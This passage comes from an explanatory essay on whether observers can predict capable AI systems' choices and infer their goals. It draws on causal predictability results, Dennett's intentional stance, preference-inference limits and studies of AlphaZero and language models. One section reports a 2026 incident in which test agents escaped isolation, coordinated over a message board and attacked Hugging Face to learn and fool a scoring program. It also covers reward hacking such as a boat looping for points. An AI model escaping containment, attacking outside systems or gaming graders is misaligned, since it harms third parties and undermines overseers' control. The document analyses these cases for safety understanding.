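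But a logical inductor's future self is the same procedure after more time to think. The inductor also doesn't choose actions, whereas a designer has to decide whether to switch on a new machine. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still listed Vingean reflection as an open problem. The results they knew of covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any option above a fixed standard instead of looking for the best one.

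## Why a known goal can leave both plan and result open

A forecaster with unlimited time could finish calculations whose results a logical inductor can only estimate. She could still fail to predict an agent whose goal she knows exactly, because its choice also depends on its beliefs, and it may know facts that she doesn't. Its goal may also leave out the parts of the outcome that she cares about.

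### One goal, two world models

In the medical example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and its goal is to make as many patients healthy as possible. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can observe a patient's type directly. Patients of types 1 and 4 have a blood pressure of 1, and the other three types have a blood pressure of 0.

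Under ordinary conditions, treatment 0 makes 40 per cent of patients healthy and treatment 1 makes 60 per cent healthy. The system has learned this, so an observer can be sure that it will choose treatment 1. Then doctors give every patient a second drug that fixes blood pressure at 1. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4. But types 2, 3 and 5 have never had that blood pressure, so there are no data on how they will respond, and the system's world model has to fill the gap. Here are two ways to fill it:

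| Blood pressure fixed at 1 | Treatment 0 cures | Treatment 1 cures | System chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **World model A** | Type 4 (0.2 of patients) | Types 1, 3, 4 and 5 (0.8) | Treatment 1 |
| **World model B** | Types 2, 3, 4 and 5 (0.8) | Types 1 and 4 (0.4) | Treatment 0 |

Both models fit the data because they differ only about patients in a condition that has never occurred. For those patients, the same goal can lead to opposite choices depending on which model the system uses, even if the system is no cleverer than the observer. If she knew which model it used, she could work out its choice in seconds.

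The general result rests on several assumptions. The system chooses whatever its world model rates highest, and it is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the environment where people have observed it. The observer sees the situations, the decisions and the results, including the system's score, but not the world model. The system has tried every decision often enough for her to know all the probabilities exactly.

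Bellot and colleagues call the system weakly predictable in a new situation if she can rule out at least one decision because some alternative is better under every world model that fits the data. They call it strongly predictable if she can rule out every decision except one. With two treatments, the definitions are equivalent because ruling out one treatment leaves only the other. With 20 options, a system could be weakly predictable even if she can rule out only one. That may be enough for her if that option is the dangerous one.

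Their Theorem 1 gives an exact test for changes that fix a variable at some value *z*, as the drug does. If the system knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can rule out decision *d\** when some other decision *d* satisfies

$$P_d(z)\,\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z] \;>\; P_{d^*}(z)\,\mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y \mid z] + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

*P(z)* is the share of patients who had the value *z* before the change, and *E[Y | z]* is the average result for those patients, on a scale from 0 to 1. The left side is the worst that *d* could do, where patients who already had the value *z* get the same results as before and everyone else gets the worst possible result. The right side is the best that *d\** could do, where everyone else gets the best possible result. If the worst case for *d* beats the best case for *d\**, no world model that fits the data would lead the system to choose *d\**.

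In the example, 40 per cent of patients already have blood pressure 1. Treatment 1 cures all of them, and treatment 0 cures half. Once everybody takes the drug, treatment 1 will cure between 40 and 100 per cent of all patients, while treatment 0 could cure as many as 80 per cent (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8). The observer therefore can't rule out either treatment. If 90 per cent of patients already had blood pressure 1, with the same cure rates among them, treatment 1 would cure at least 90 per cent of all patients and treatment 0 at most 55 per cent, so she could be certain of the system's choice. How well she can predict the system depends on how much of the new situation the system has already encountered.

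The converse also holds. If no decision passes the test, there are always two world models that fit the data and lead to different choices, so she can't do better by analysing the same data more cleverly. Observing the system in more environments can help, because it narrows the range of possible models. A trial of the drug itself would supply the missing cases. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if she and the system know only that something about patients' blood pressure will change, but not what, she can't rule out any decision, whatever she has observed.

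Real systems meet these assumptions only roughly, and each departure makes prediction harder. In the example, the system could believe that treatment 1 is up to 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0. This limit rises to 55 points in the paper's illustration if the system's beliefs about the original environment may be slightly wrong. It rises to 64 points if the system might also pursue its own measure of health, one that counts at least 90 per cent of healthy patients as healthy. If the observer has no idea how the system's measure relates to real health, the limit is 100 points, and the system's past choices do not help predict its next one.

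Some of the system's beliefs stay hidden however much she observes. By one standard, a decision is fair to a patient if he would have fared equally well under it had he belonged to another group. Any behaviour is compatible with the system believing that this condition holds. She can therefore never conclude from its behaviour that it means to be unfair, or that it is close to being fair.

More capable systems may be easier to predict in one respect. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, and gives a procedure for recovering that knowledge from its choices. If the medical system were known to adapt well to new drugs, its world model would probably be close to the truth, and a pharmacologist who knew what the drug does could predict its choice. The argument has limits because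 capable agents aren't equally good at everything, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) tries to certify an agent's world model only for the particular steps where the agent performs reliably.

### Plans an observer would not recognise

The pharmacologist can use the accuracy of the system's world model only because her own is accurate too. In an example from Arbital, the observer is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. He can understand a plan to bring in water from a nearby river and run it over the surfaces inside. But when a visitor from the 21st century shows him a sketch of an air conditioner, he sees no reason why it would cool anything, because he doesn't know the facts that make it work. Arbital calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it can succeed with strategies that an observer wouldn't recognise as working even if she saw them in advance.

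Failing to recognise that a plan would work is different from failing to think of it. An airport passenger may never have thought of cutting through the hospital car park, but she sees that it will save time as soon as the driver mentions it. Showing the medieval observer the sketch doesn't help him, because he would still put it near the bottom of a list of ways to cool a house.

The difference matters if people want to approve an agent's plans before it acts. The passenger can agree to the car park, or object that ambulances use it. The medieval observer can't tell from the sketch whether the machine will cool the house, poison the people in it, or do nothing, so he must either accept the plan on trust or risk rejecting one that would work.

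He may be as clever as any modern engineer, but he doesn't know the relation between pressure and temperature, which the engineer learned at school rather than discovered. The engineer could explain it to him or simply switch the machine on. Neither an explanation nor a demonstration would help a weak chess player find a grandmaster's moves, because the player already knows all the rules and lacks only the ability to calculate.

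Strong uncontainability can leave the result open as well as the plan. If the medieval observer trusts his visitor's skill, he can predict a cool house without understanding the machine. But if he is sure that nobody could make a room colder than the river in August, he will wrongly predict that the visitor will fail. Even if he gets the temperature right, he won't foresee that the machine blows hot air into the street or that the house now depends on electricity.

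An observer can't list the facts she doesn't know, so she can only estimate how often such surprises will occur. They are probably rarer in ordinary chemistry, whose rules people have tested thoroughly, than in human psychology, where much remains unknown. Known physical laws rule out some strategies however capable the agent is, but people today probably still have important facts to learn, as every earlier generation did.

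### What a goal leaves out

A passenger who asks to reach the airport by six doesn't need to tell most drivers to keep to a safe speed, stop at red lights and avoid her neighbour's flower bed, because they care about these things anyway. An agent that cared only about the arrival time would drive over the flower bed if that saved a second. The damage would be a side effect, because flattened flowers don't help the agent arrive. The passenger could correctly predict that she would be on time without predicting the damage to her neighbour's flowers.

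Sometimes the unwelcome part of the outcome is what satisfies the goal. In *Unforeseen maximum*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who tells an AI system to produce smiles, expecting it to make people happy. The system finds that it can get far more smiles by turning all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces.

The article's Arbital version applies this to computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal to give an AI system the goal of maximising its gains in compressing what it senses. An agent makes such a gain when it discovers a pattern that lets it describe its observations more briefly. Schmidhuber expected such a system to do art and science, since a good theory summarises many observations in a few lines. But the system could also make these gains by having some object encrypt long streams of 1s or 0s and then reveal the key. The data look random and can't be compressed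 until the system gets the key. It can then compress them to almost nothing and repeat the process.

Write *U* for the goal that the designer states and *V* for what she actually wants. She considers a set of options *Π_N* and the agent has a larger set *Π_M*, which includes all of hers. Their best options by the stated goal are

$$\pi_1 = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_N} U(\pi) \qquad\qquad \pi_0 = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_M} U(\pi)$$

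The agent has every option that the designer considered, so *U(π₀)* is at least as high as *U(π₁)*. The designer can therefore predict that the agent will score at least as well as she planned. But *U(π₀)* sets no lower limit on *V(π₀)*, which can be far below *V(π₁)*. For example, the system could have achieved the enormous gains in compression that Schmidhuber predicted without doing any of the science he expected.

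Schmidhuber didn't think of the encryption trick, but he would have recognised it if someone had described it, since anyone can follow it after hearing it once. Someone else did think of it, so a designer can reduce the risk by asking other people to look for ways of satisfying her goal that she would hate, though they may miss some too.

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when a system satisfies its stated goal in a way its designers didn't intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known example from about ten years earlier, in which an AI agent played a boat-racing game. The agent earned rewards for collecting targets, and it learned to collect the same ones over and over instead of finishing the course. Someone who knew how the agent earned rewards could have predicted a high score, but would have needed to study the course to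 predict that the boat would never reach the finish. The agent had tried many more ways of steering the boat than its designers had thought about, though it wasn't more intelligent than they were.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software weaknesses, and it knew exactly what their task was. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from a program by exploiting one particular weakness in it. OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

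The AI evaluator METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days to find out what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack, though no human had told them to do either.

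OpenAI had tested the barriers around the agents, but the agents found flaws that nobody at the company knew about. People could understand these flaws but had failed to find them. OpenAI reported them to the software's maker after learning of them. OpenAI also says that its monitoring system, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

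Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before the breach, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and getting access to the internet in late May. Somebody who had put these observations together could have predicted more escapes, though probably not an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

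The agents' motive was harder to establish than their conduct. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had wanted the solutions to their test and had been "hyperfocused" on finding one. Fortune (2026) gave a similar account eight days later and suggested that the agents may not have considered this cheating. In August, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that most of the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. By the time of the attack, the agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the assigned weakness, but they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scoring program would check how they got the flag.

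The investigators based this on about 1,300 records of what agents did, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. This was far too much for three people to read, so they used AI agents to analyse it. One analysis of 100 of the agents that joined at the busiest time found that about 60 per cent mainly wanted to understand the scoring program or get its code, while roughly 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the classifications in detail. The model used for the analysis was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The percentages are therefore rough, but the agents' messages to one another also concern the scoring program far more than any answer key.

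The agents were wrong about the scoring program. OpenAI's version checked only whether the flag was correct, so an agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks. An observer who knew the task and the real scoring rules, and assumed that the agents wanted high scores, would have predicted that they would do that. Instead they carried on for days without improving their scores. This case resembles the medical example, with an added difficulty. Bellot and colleagues assume that a system is right about the environment it has been working in, but these agents weren't, and an observer would have had to know about their mistake to predict what they did.

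Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only help the others, occasionally after other agents had pressured them. An observer who thought each agent wanted only to pass its own test would also have failed to predict this.

Once the attack was under way, the agents' behaviour became much more regular. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. A few wrote that it was unethical and stayed out. Someone watching the board on the morning of 11 July could usually have predicted what the next agent to arrive would do, though almost nobody would have predicted it a week earlier.

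### Whether the goals were to blame

One could reply that these cases show badly stated goals, not unpredictable agents. That fits the boat well, since it did what it was rewarded for. A designer who wanted it to finish the race should have rewarded finishing.

Some evidence from the Hugging Face incident also supports the reply. OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI had given many agents a task they couldn't do and little reason to stop trying. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack computer systems during the same test, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. Because this conduct depends so strongly on the set-up, designers can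 partly control it, and they can predict it better if they test each set-up first.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the written instructions made clear that an agent should use only the assigned weakness, and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. In the sample of records the investigators checked for this, agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task. The investigators found none that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of it.

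A defender of the reply could say that the agents' real goal came from their training, whatever the instructions said. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly tried complex kinds of cheating, such as searching for hidden files or the evaluation code, and that the training then reinforced this. On that view, the agents had learned to try to pass by any means, and the instructions described only how OpenAI hoped they would do it. If that is right, as it may well be, OpenAI didn't know its agents' goal when it started the test and could only infer it from what they did. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether such conduct can be traced to particular training runs, and that METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months.

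Stating a goal well also requires some of the foresight the reply assumes designers have. A designer can forbid molecular smiley faces only after she has thought of them, and the agent may have other options she would dislike just as much. General restrictions avoid part of this problem. An engineer who limits a dam's gates to settings she has proved safe doesn't have to imagine every way of causing a flood. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that fairly general instructions and controls can help a lot even without a proof. They may still not be enough for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once, since a single agent started the message board that about 1,200 used.

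The reply doesn't apply to the medical case. The doctors wanted healthy patients, and the system's goal was to produce as many as possible. It had no loophole to exploit and no reason to deceive anyone, but the observer still couldn't tell which treatment it would choose.

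## Whether human concepts can capture a machine's intentions

In the medical example, the observer knew the system's goal but couldn't tell what it would do. People more often face the reverse problem of working out an agent's goal from what it does. They routinely do this with one another, mostly without noticing. To do it with a machine more capable than themselves, they need a method of inference that works for machines and concepts that let them understand the machine's goals and plans.

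### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance relies on the laws of nature, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that a thing will work as its makers intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But they would need the physical stance to predict what the clock would do if it were filled with liquid helium.

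An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its purpose and its place in the world, and then what it ought to want. She predicts that it will do whatever best serves those desires, given those beliefs.

Dennett gives rules for both steps. An agent ought to believe all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. People ought to want things like survival, food and comfort, and whatever they think is the best way to get them. A false belief or a self-destructive desire needs a special explanation. The observer starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and lowers her estimate when the facts require it.

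The method is so familiar that people overlook how powerful it is. In Dennett's example, someone hears Mrs Gardner answer a call from her husband. She asks whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and tells him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The listener predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who had to calculate the motion of every particle to make the same prediction would need vastly more information, and the listener's success would look like magic to him.

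In chess, the intentional stance seldom identifies a single move, but Dennett estimates that it leaves only about half a dozen worth considering. If an observer can narrow 20 equally likely moves to six, the surprisal of the next move falls from 4.3 bits to 2.6.

Attributing beliefs is sometimes too easy. Dennett imagines crediting the lectern in a lecture hall with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. Attributing beliefs and desires is worthwhile only when it yields predictions that the observer couldn't otherwise have made.

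Dennett's chess player can predict that a chess computer won't take her knight, because that would lose it a rook and it doesn't want to lose one. She knows what the computer ought to want because its makers built it to win. When a machine has no such obvious purpose, an observer has little basis for working out what it ought to want. Dennett's list of basic desires describes people, and a machine need not want food, comfort or even its own survival. Even an observer who knows what a more capable machine wants has trouble working out how it will get it, as a weaker chess player does against a stronger one.

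Dennett gives a reason to think that belief and desire would still be the right kind of concept for describing a superintelligence. He imagines Martians so superior that they could predict every human movement from physics alone. He argues that if they observe, form theories and communicate, they must regard themselves as having beliefs and desires, and so must have those concepts. The same reasoning would apply to a superintelligence that did these things.

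Human concepts such as belief and intention may still be too rough for some questions. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) argues that they have meaning only within approximate theories and break down when someone demands a precise definition for every possible situation. Dennett accepts that when people deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. Such cases could be much more common in a machine with an unfamiliar design.

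In *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one commenter accepts the stance as an account of how people think about agents but denies that it can support arguments about the risks of AI. The commenter says those arguments need other evidence, such as how the systems work inside. One suggestion in the discussion is to make the stance more demanding by requiring a description of a system's beliefs and goals to predict its behaviour in new kinds of situation. A description invented to fit past behaviour, like the one of the lectern, would usually fail that test.

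### One policy, three explanations

Even an observer who could predict everything an agent did might not know what it wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this by splitting an agent into two parts. The reward function *R* expresses its goal, and the planner *p* is whatever turns that goal into behaviour, including all the agent's biases and blunders. If *π* is the agent's policy, meaning what it does in every situation, then

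$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer sees only the policy *π* and has to recover both the planner *p* and the goal *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any goal, some planner produces that policy from that goal. Their proof takes one line, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the goal is.

Suppose, for example, that a machine controls the door of a hall. It opens the door whenever the fire alarm sounds and keeps it shut the rest of the time, and an observer knows that it will always do this. Here are three explanations of what it does during an alarm:

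| Explanation | Value of an open door | Value of a shut door | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rational, wants the door open** | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest value | Opens the door |
| **Anti-rational, wants the door shut** | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest value | Opens the door |
| **No goal** | 0 | 0 | Ignores the values and follows a fixed rule | Opens the door |

When there is no alarm, the values of the open and shut door swap in the first two rows, the fixed rule in the third is to shut the door, and all three explanations again give the same result. On the second explanation, the machine wants people trapped in a fire and always makes the worst possible choice for achieving that. This sounds absurd, but it fits everything the machine does.

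An observer can predict the door without choosing among the three explanations, but she has to choose if an engineer is about to improve the machine's reasoning without changing its goal. If the first explanation is right, the improved machine will go on opening the door during fires. If the second is right, it will start keeping people in, because it will now choose what it has wanted all along. If the third is right, it has no reason to prefer either outcome. So even someone who knows exactly how a machine behaves today may be unable to predict its more capable successor.

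Armstrong and Mindermann mainly consider the reverse case, in which a machine watches people, infers what they want and acts on it. They cite an earlier proof that, if the machine knows nothing about the true goal, then for any choice it makes there is some possible goal by which that choice is at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

Watching for longer doesn't solve the problem, because the observer already knows the agent's whole policy. It would help with a more familiar problem, inferring the goal of an agent she knows is perfectly rational. Observing that agent in enough different environments would leave only a harmless uncertainty about scale, such as whether it values an open door at 1 or at 10.

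### Why preferring simpler explanations doesn't help

The natural response is that the second explanation is needlessly complicated, so the observer should reject it by Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as Legg did, by the length *K* of the shortest program that writes something down. Anyone who has a planner and a goal can apply one to the other and obtain the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself:

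$$K(p, R) \;\ge\; K(\pi) - c$$

where *c* is a small constant. But a few lines of code are enough to turn a description of the policy into any of the three explanations in the table. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

The first explanation is also less sensible than it looks, because its goal only restates what the machine does. If we explained a man walking into a glass door the same way, we would say he wanted to walk into it. A sensible explanation is that he wanted to go outside and didn't notice the glass.

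Sensible accounts of people tend to be long. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would have to specify how strong this bias is for each good and decide what counts as a bias and what counts as a taste. These details make the account longer than the empty explanations, so Occam's razor favours the empty ones.

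That last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that expresses the sensible account in a single symbol. Their point about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. Putting a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner in any account of an agent gives an account with the opposite goal that is almost exactly as simple.

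### What people assume about one another

People still judge one another's goals all the time, and they often agree about who is acting irrationally. Since observation and simplicity aren't enough to reveal those goals, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must also share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what kinds of mistake they make. Someone who sees the man hit the glass door assumes that people dislike pain and sometimes overlook glass, so she never considers that he did it on purpose.

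Such assumptions presumably work because people have similar bodies, needs and upbringings. They are less reliable when these differ, even among humans. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. The assumptions may not fit a machine. OpenAI's racing boat collected rewards very successfully by going round in circles, but a spectator would naturally think that it wanted to finish the race and had got stuck.

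The problem doesn't necessarily shrink as machines become more capable. An observer who expects a highly capable agent to make few mistakes, and so assumes it is almost perfectly rational, can rule out the second and third explanations of the door. But capability alone doesn't justify that assumption, because an agent that picks the worst action every time has to rank its options just as accurately as one that picks the best.

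A better reply is that people know more about machines than how they behave. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem limits only what an observer can learn from a policy. Deep Blue's programmers also knew the procedure behind its moves, because they had written it to choose the move with the highest rating, so they could rule out that it was trying to lose and failing. The reply is weaker for systems that acquire their behaviour in training. Nobody writes down these systems' goals, and anyone who looks for a goal inside one needs some idea of what it would look like.

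The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also had the agents' written reasoning, which showed that the agents were mistaken about the scoring rules. But the investigators had to assume that the written reasons were related to the agents' actual reasons, as people do when they ask one another for reasons. Researchers have begun to test experimentally how well such assumptions hold for language models.

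### Concepts that may be out of reach

An observer may correctly conclude that a machine has a goal and still lack the concepts needed to understand what the goal is. The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" for this kind of limit in a 1989 paper on consciousness. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. McGinn points out that a monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat can't, and that people can grasp some things that a monkey can't. He regards minds as biological products with biases and blind spots, so he sees no reason to expect human minds to be able to grasp everything. He thinks the brain has a natural property that explains consciousness, but that people can't form the concept of it.

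McGinn's comparison can be extended to machines, though his paper isn't about them. A monkey in a laboratory might learn to predict when a physicist will arrive, where she will sit and when she will eat. But it couldn't predict that a wrong value for the electron's charge will lead her to repeat yesterday's measurement, because it has no concept of an electron. If a superintelligence had concepts that humans can't form, people might likewise learn its habits without ever being able to state its intentions.

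The physicist David Deutsch rejects the comparison. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. Any general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that another can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations is universal in a similar way. A superintelligence could think faster and remember more than people do, but people could use machines to make up the difference. On this view, animals set no precedent because they don't create explanations at all, and there is no further threshold above the one humans have crossed.

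Both views look weaker once we distinguish following each step of an explanation from understanding the whole. Suppose a machine explains a plan in a billion small steps, each of which a person can check. At one step a second, without sleep, she would finish in just under 32 years. She would then know that every step was sound, but she would have forgotten most of them and might have no idea why the plan works or what would happen if step 400 million went wrong.

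The comparison with computers shows only that people could follow such an explanation. Someone with enough paper could carry out every operation of a Go program by hand and understand Go no better than before. Deutsch's argument also requires that people can always find a version of the explanation short enough to hold in mind.

Human concepts can often capture a machine's intentions. An engineer can explain an air conditioner in terms of pressure and temperature without tracking its molecules. Such concepts let people understand as a whole what they could otherwise only check piece by piece. But it isn't clear that every plan has a short explanation that keeps the parts people care about. Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler versions of most of the cellular automata they studied, but some of those versions left out nearly everything of interest.

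The same distinction weakens McGinn's argument. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) argues that he confuses being unable to find a theory intuitive with being unable to state it. McGinn says the link between brain and consciousness strikes people as miraculous or eerie. Even if people never lost that feeling, they might still be able to state the correct theory. Physicists are in roughly this position with quantum mechanics. They use it to make extremely accurate predictions, although many admit they can't picture what it describes. People might similarly write down a machine's goal and predict from it without any intuitive sense of why a mind would want such a thing. A rat can't do this, so the comparison with animals probably exaggerates how helpless people would be.

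Neither side has a proof, and a forecaster may not need one. Even if Deutsch is right that people could eventually understand a superior machine, an official who has one afternoon to approve its plan may not understand it in time.

### Learning from machines that play better

Board games provide some evidence, because machines already surpass the best humans at them and everyone knows the machines' goal. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, its 37th move surprised both Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo's developers later reported that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the move as exceptionally strong and uses it as the main example of knowledge that only a machine had.

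When AlphaGo played move 37, spectators had no reason to doubt that its goal was to win, but they failed to see the intermediate aim that the move served, which was part of its intention. Go players have since explained the move, but they did so knowing that AlphaGo had played it and won. Their explanations may therefore fit the move without helping anyone predict others. To find out whether people have understood a machine's idea, someone has to test them on positions they haven't seen.

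Schut and her co-authors did this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing only against itself. An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the activity of AlphaZero's neural network, although the program had never seen a human game. A machine can evidently arrive at human concepts without copying them, at least when it faces the same problem as humans. But searching only for human concepts won't reveal any others it may have learned.

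To find new ones, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines that it had considered. They looked for a pattern *v* in the network's activity that satisfied

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

where *z⁺* is the activity along the preferred line and *z⁻* the activity along a worse one. In other words, the pattern had to be at least as strong throughout the line that AlphaZero chose. Among the patterns that qualified, they favoured those involving few parts of the network. They then kept a pattern only if examples of it helped another program learn and if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

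In one of the resulting positions, Black's king is exposed, and most players would press the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row and begins to shift its pieces to the other side of the board. The plan is slow and gives Black time to recover, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues found such concepts hard to name without oversimplifying, so they taught them through examples.

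Their pupils were four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives the details. Each player worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three phases. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per phase for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, which gives these approximate counts:

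| Player | Before teaching | After teaching | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 5 |
| **Second** | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | 3 |
| **Third** | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 2 |
| **Fourth** | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | 1 |

The players' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle, which could easily be luck. Practice may also explain some of the gains, because the scores compare each player only with his own earlier performance. Schut and colleagues describe one concept that the players learned from the teaching and another that they didn't.

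The study is evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman machine knows. It can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers filtered out the concepts that were hard to teach and chose pupils who were closer to AlphaZero's level than almost anyone else alive. An average club player might have learned nothing from the same examples.

The grandmasters became better at predicting what AlphaZero would do in positions they hadn't seen, so they were doing more than understanding its moves after the fact. Before the teaching, they missed three quarters of its choices, even though they knew its goal perfectly and had spent their lives on chess. They improved only after AlphaZero had shown them similar solutions, and even then they missed more than half.

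If a machine carried out a new kind of plan only once, people would have no earlier examples to learn from. They could understand its intention in time only if it explained the plan beforehand, perhaps by showing how it would handle simpler cases. The person approving the plan could then test her understanding as the grandmasters did, by predicting the machine's choices in further cases before seeing its answers.

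## How well present AI systems can be predicted

The grandmasters showed how much they had learned from AlphaZero by predicting its choices in positions they hadn't seen. Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Because some language models are far more capable than others, researchers can also test whether more capable models are harder to predict.

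Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, said of AI at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024 that "the more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes", according to Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024). His examples were AlphaGo's 37th move and the chess programs that surprise the best human players. He contrasted such systems with the deep learning people were used to, which he called "very predictable", according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*.

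Neither report mentions any measurements, so his claim is best treated as a hypothesis. "Unpredictable" could also mean several things. People may be unable to tell when a model will be right. A model may contradict itself, so that one answer is little help in predicting the next. It may also answer the same question differently on different days. A model can be consistent and still hard to predict, just as a chess engine that always plays the same move in the same position can still surprise people who watch it.

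### Guessing where a model will succeed

People often decide whether to trust a model with a task after trying it on something else. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how well this works. They showed each participant a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then revealed how a model had answered a different question and let the participant revise the forecast. They collected 18,972 examples with questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and economics to logic puzzles.

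Participants usually saw no connection between two randomly chosen questions and didn't change their forecasts. But their revisions followed regular patterns. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict when someone would revise. Given one pair of questions that had led to a revision and one that hadn't, BERT identified them correctly about 81 per cent of the time.

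They then used BERT's estimates in place of people's forecasts to compare eight models. Let *b* be the forecast probability that a model will answer correctly, and let *y* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The forecast scores

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Confidence earns credit when the model is right, and doubt earns credit when it is wrong. The number *α* sets how much the wrong answers count. It is 1 for someone who would use the model whenever she was at least 50 per cent sure of it, and 99 for someone who insists on being 99 per cent sure. Here are the scores for three of the models, rescaled so that perfect forecasts would score 1:

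| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alpaca (7B)** | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| **Llama-2 (70B)** | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| **GPT-4** | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score when the penalty for mistakes was small and the worst when it was very large. The scores in the last column depend almost entirely on the questions that each model got wrong. BERT's estimates gave all three models a slightly better than 60 per cent chance of getting those questions right. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the largest models after a short interaction. In one of their examples, Llama-2 correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after several swaps, then failed on an almost identical problem.

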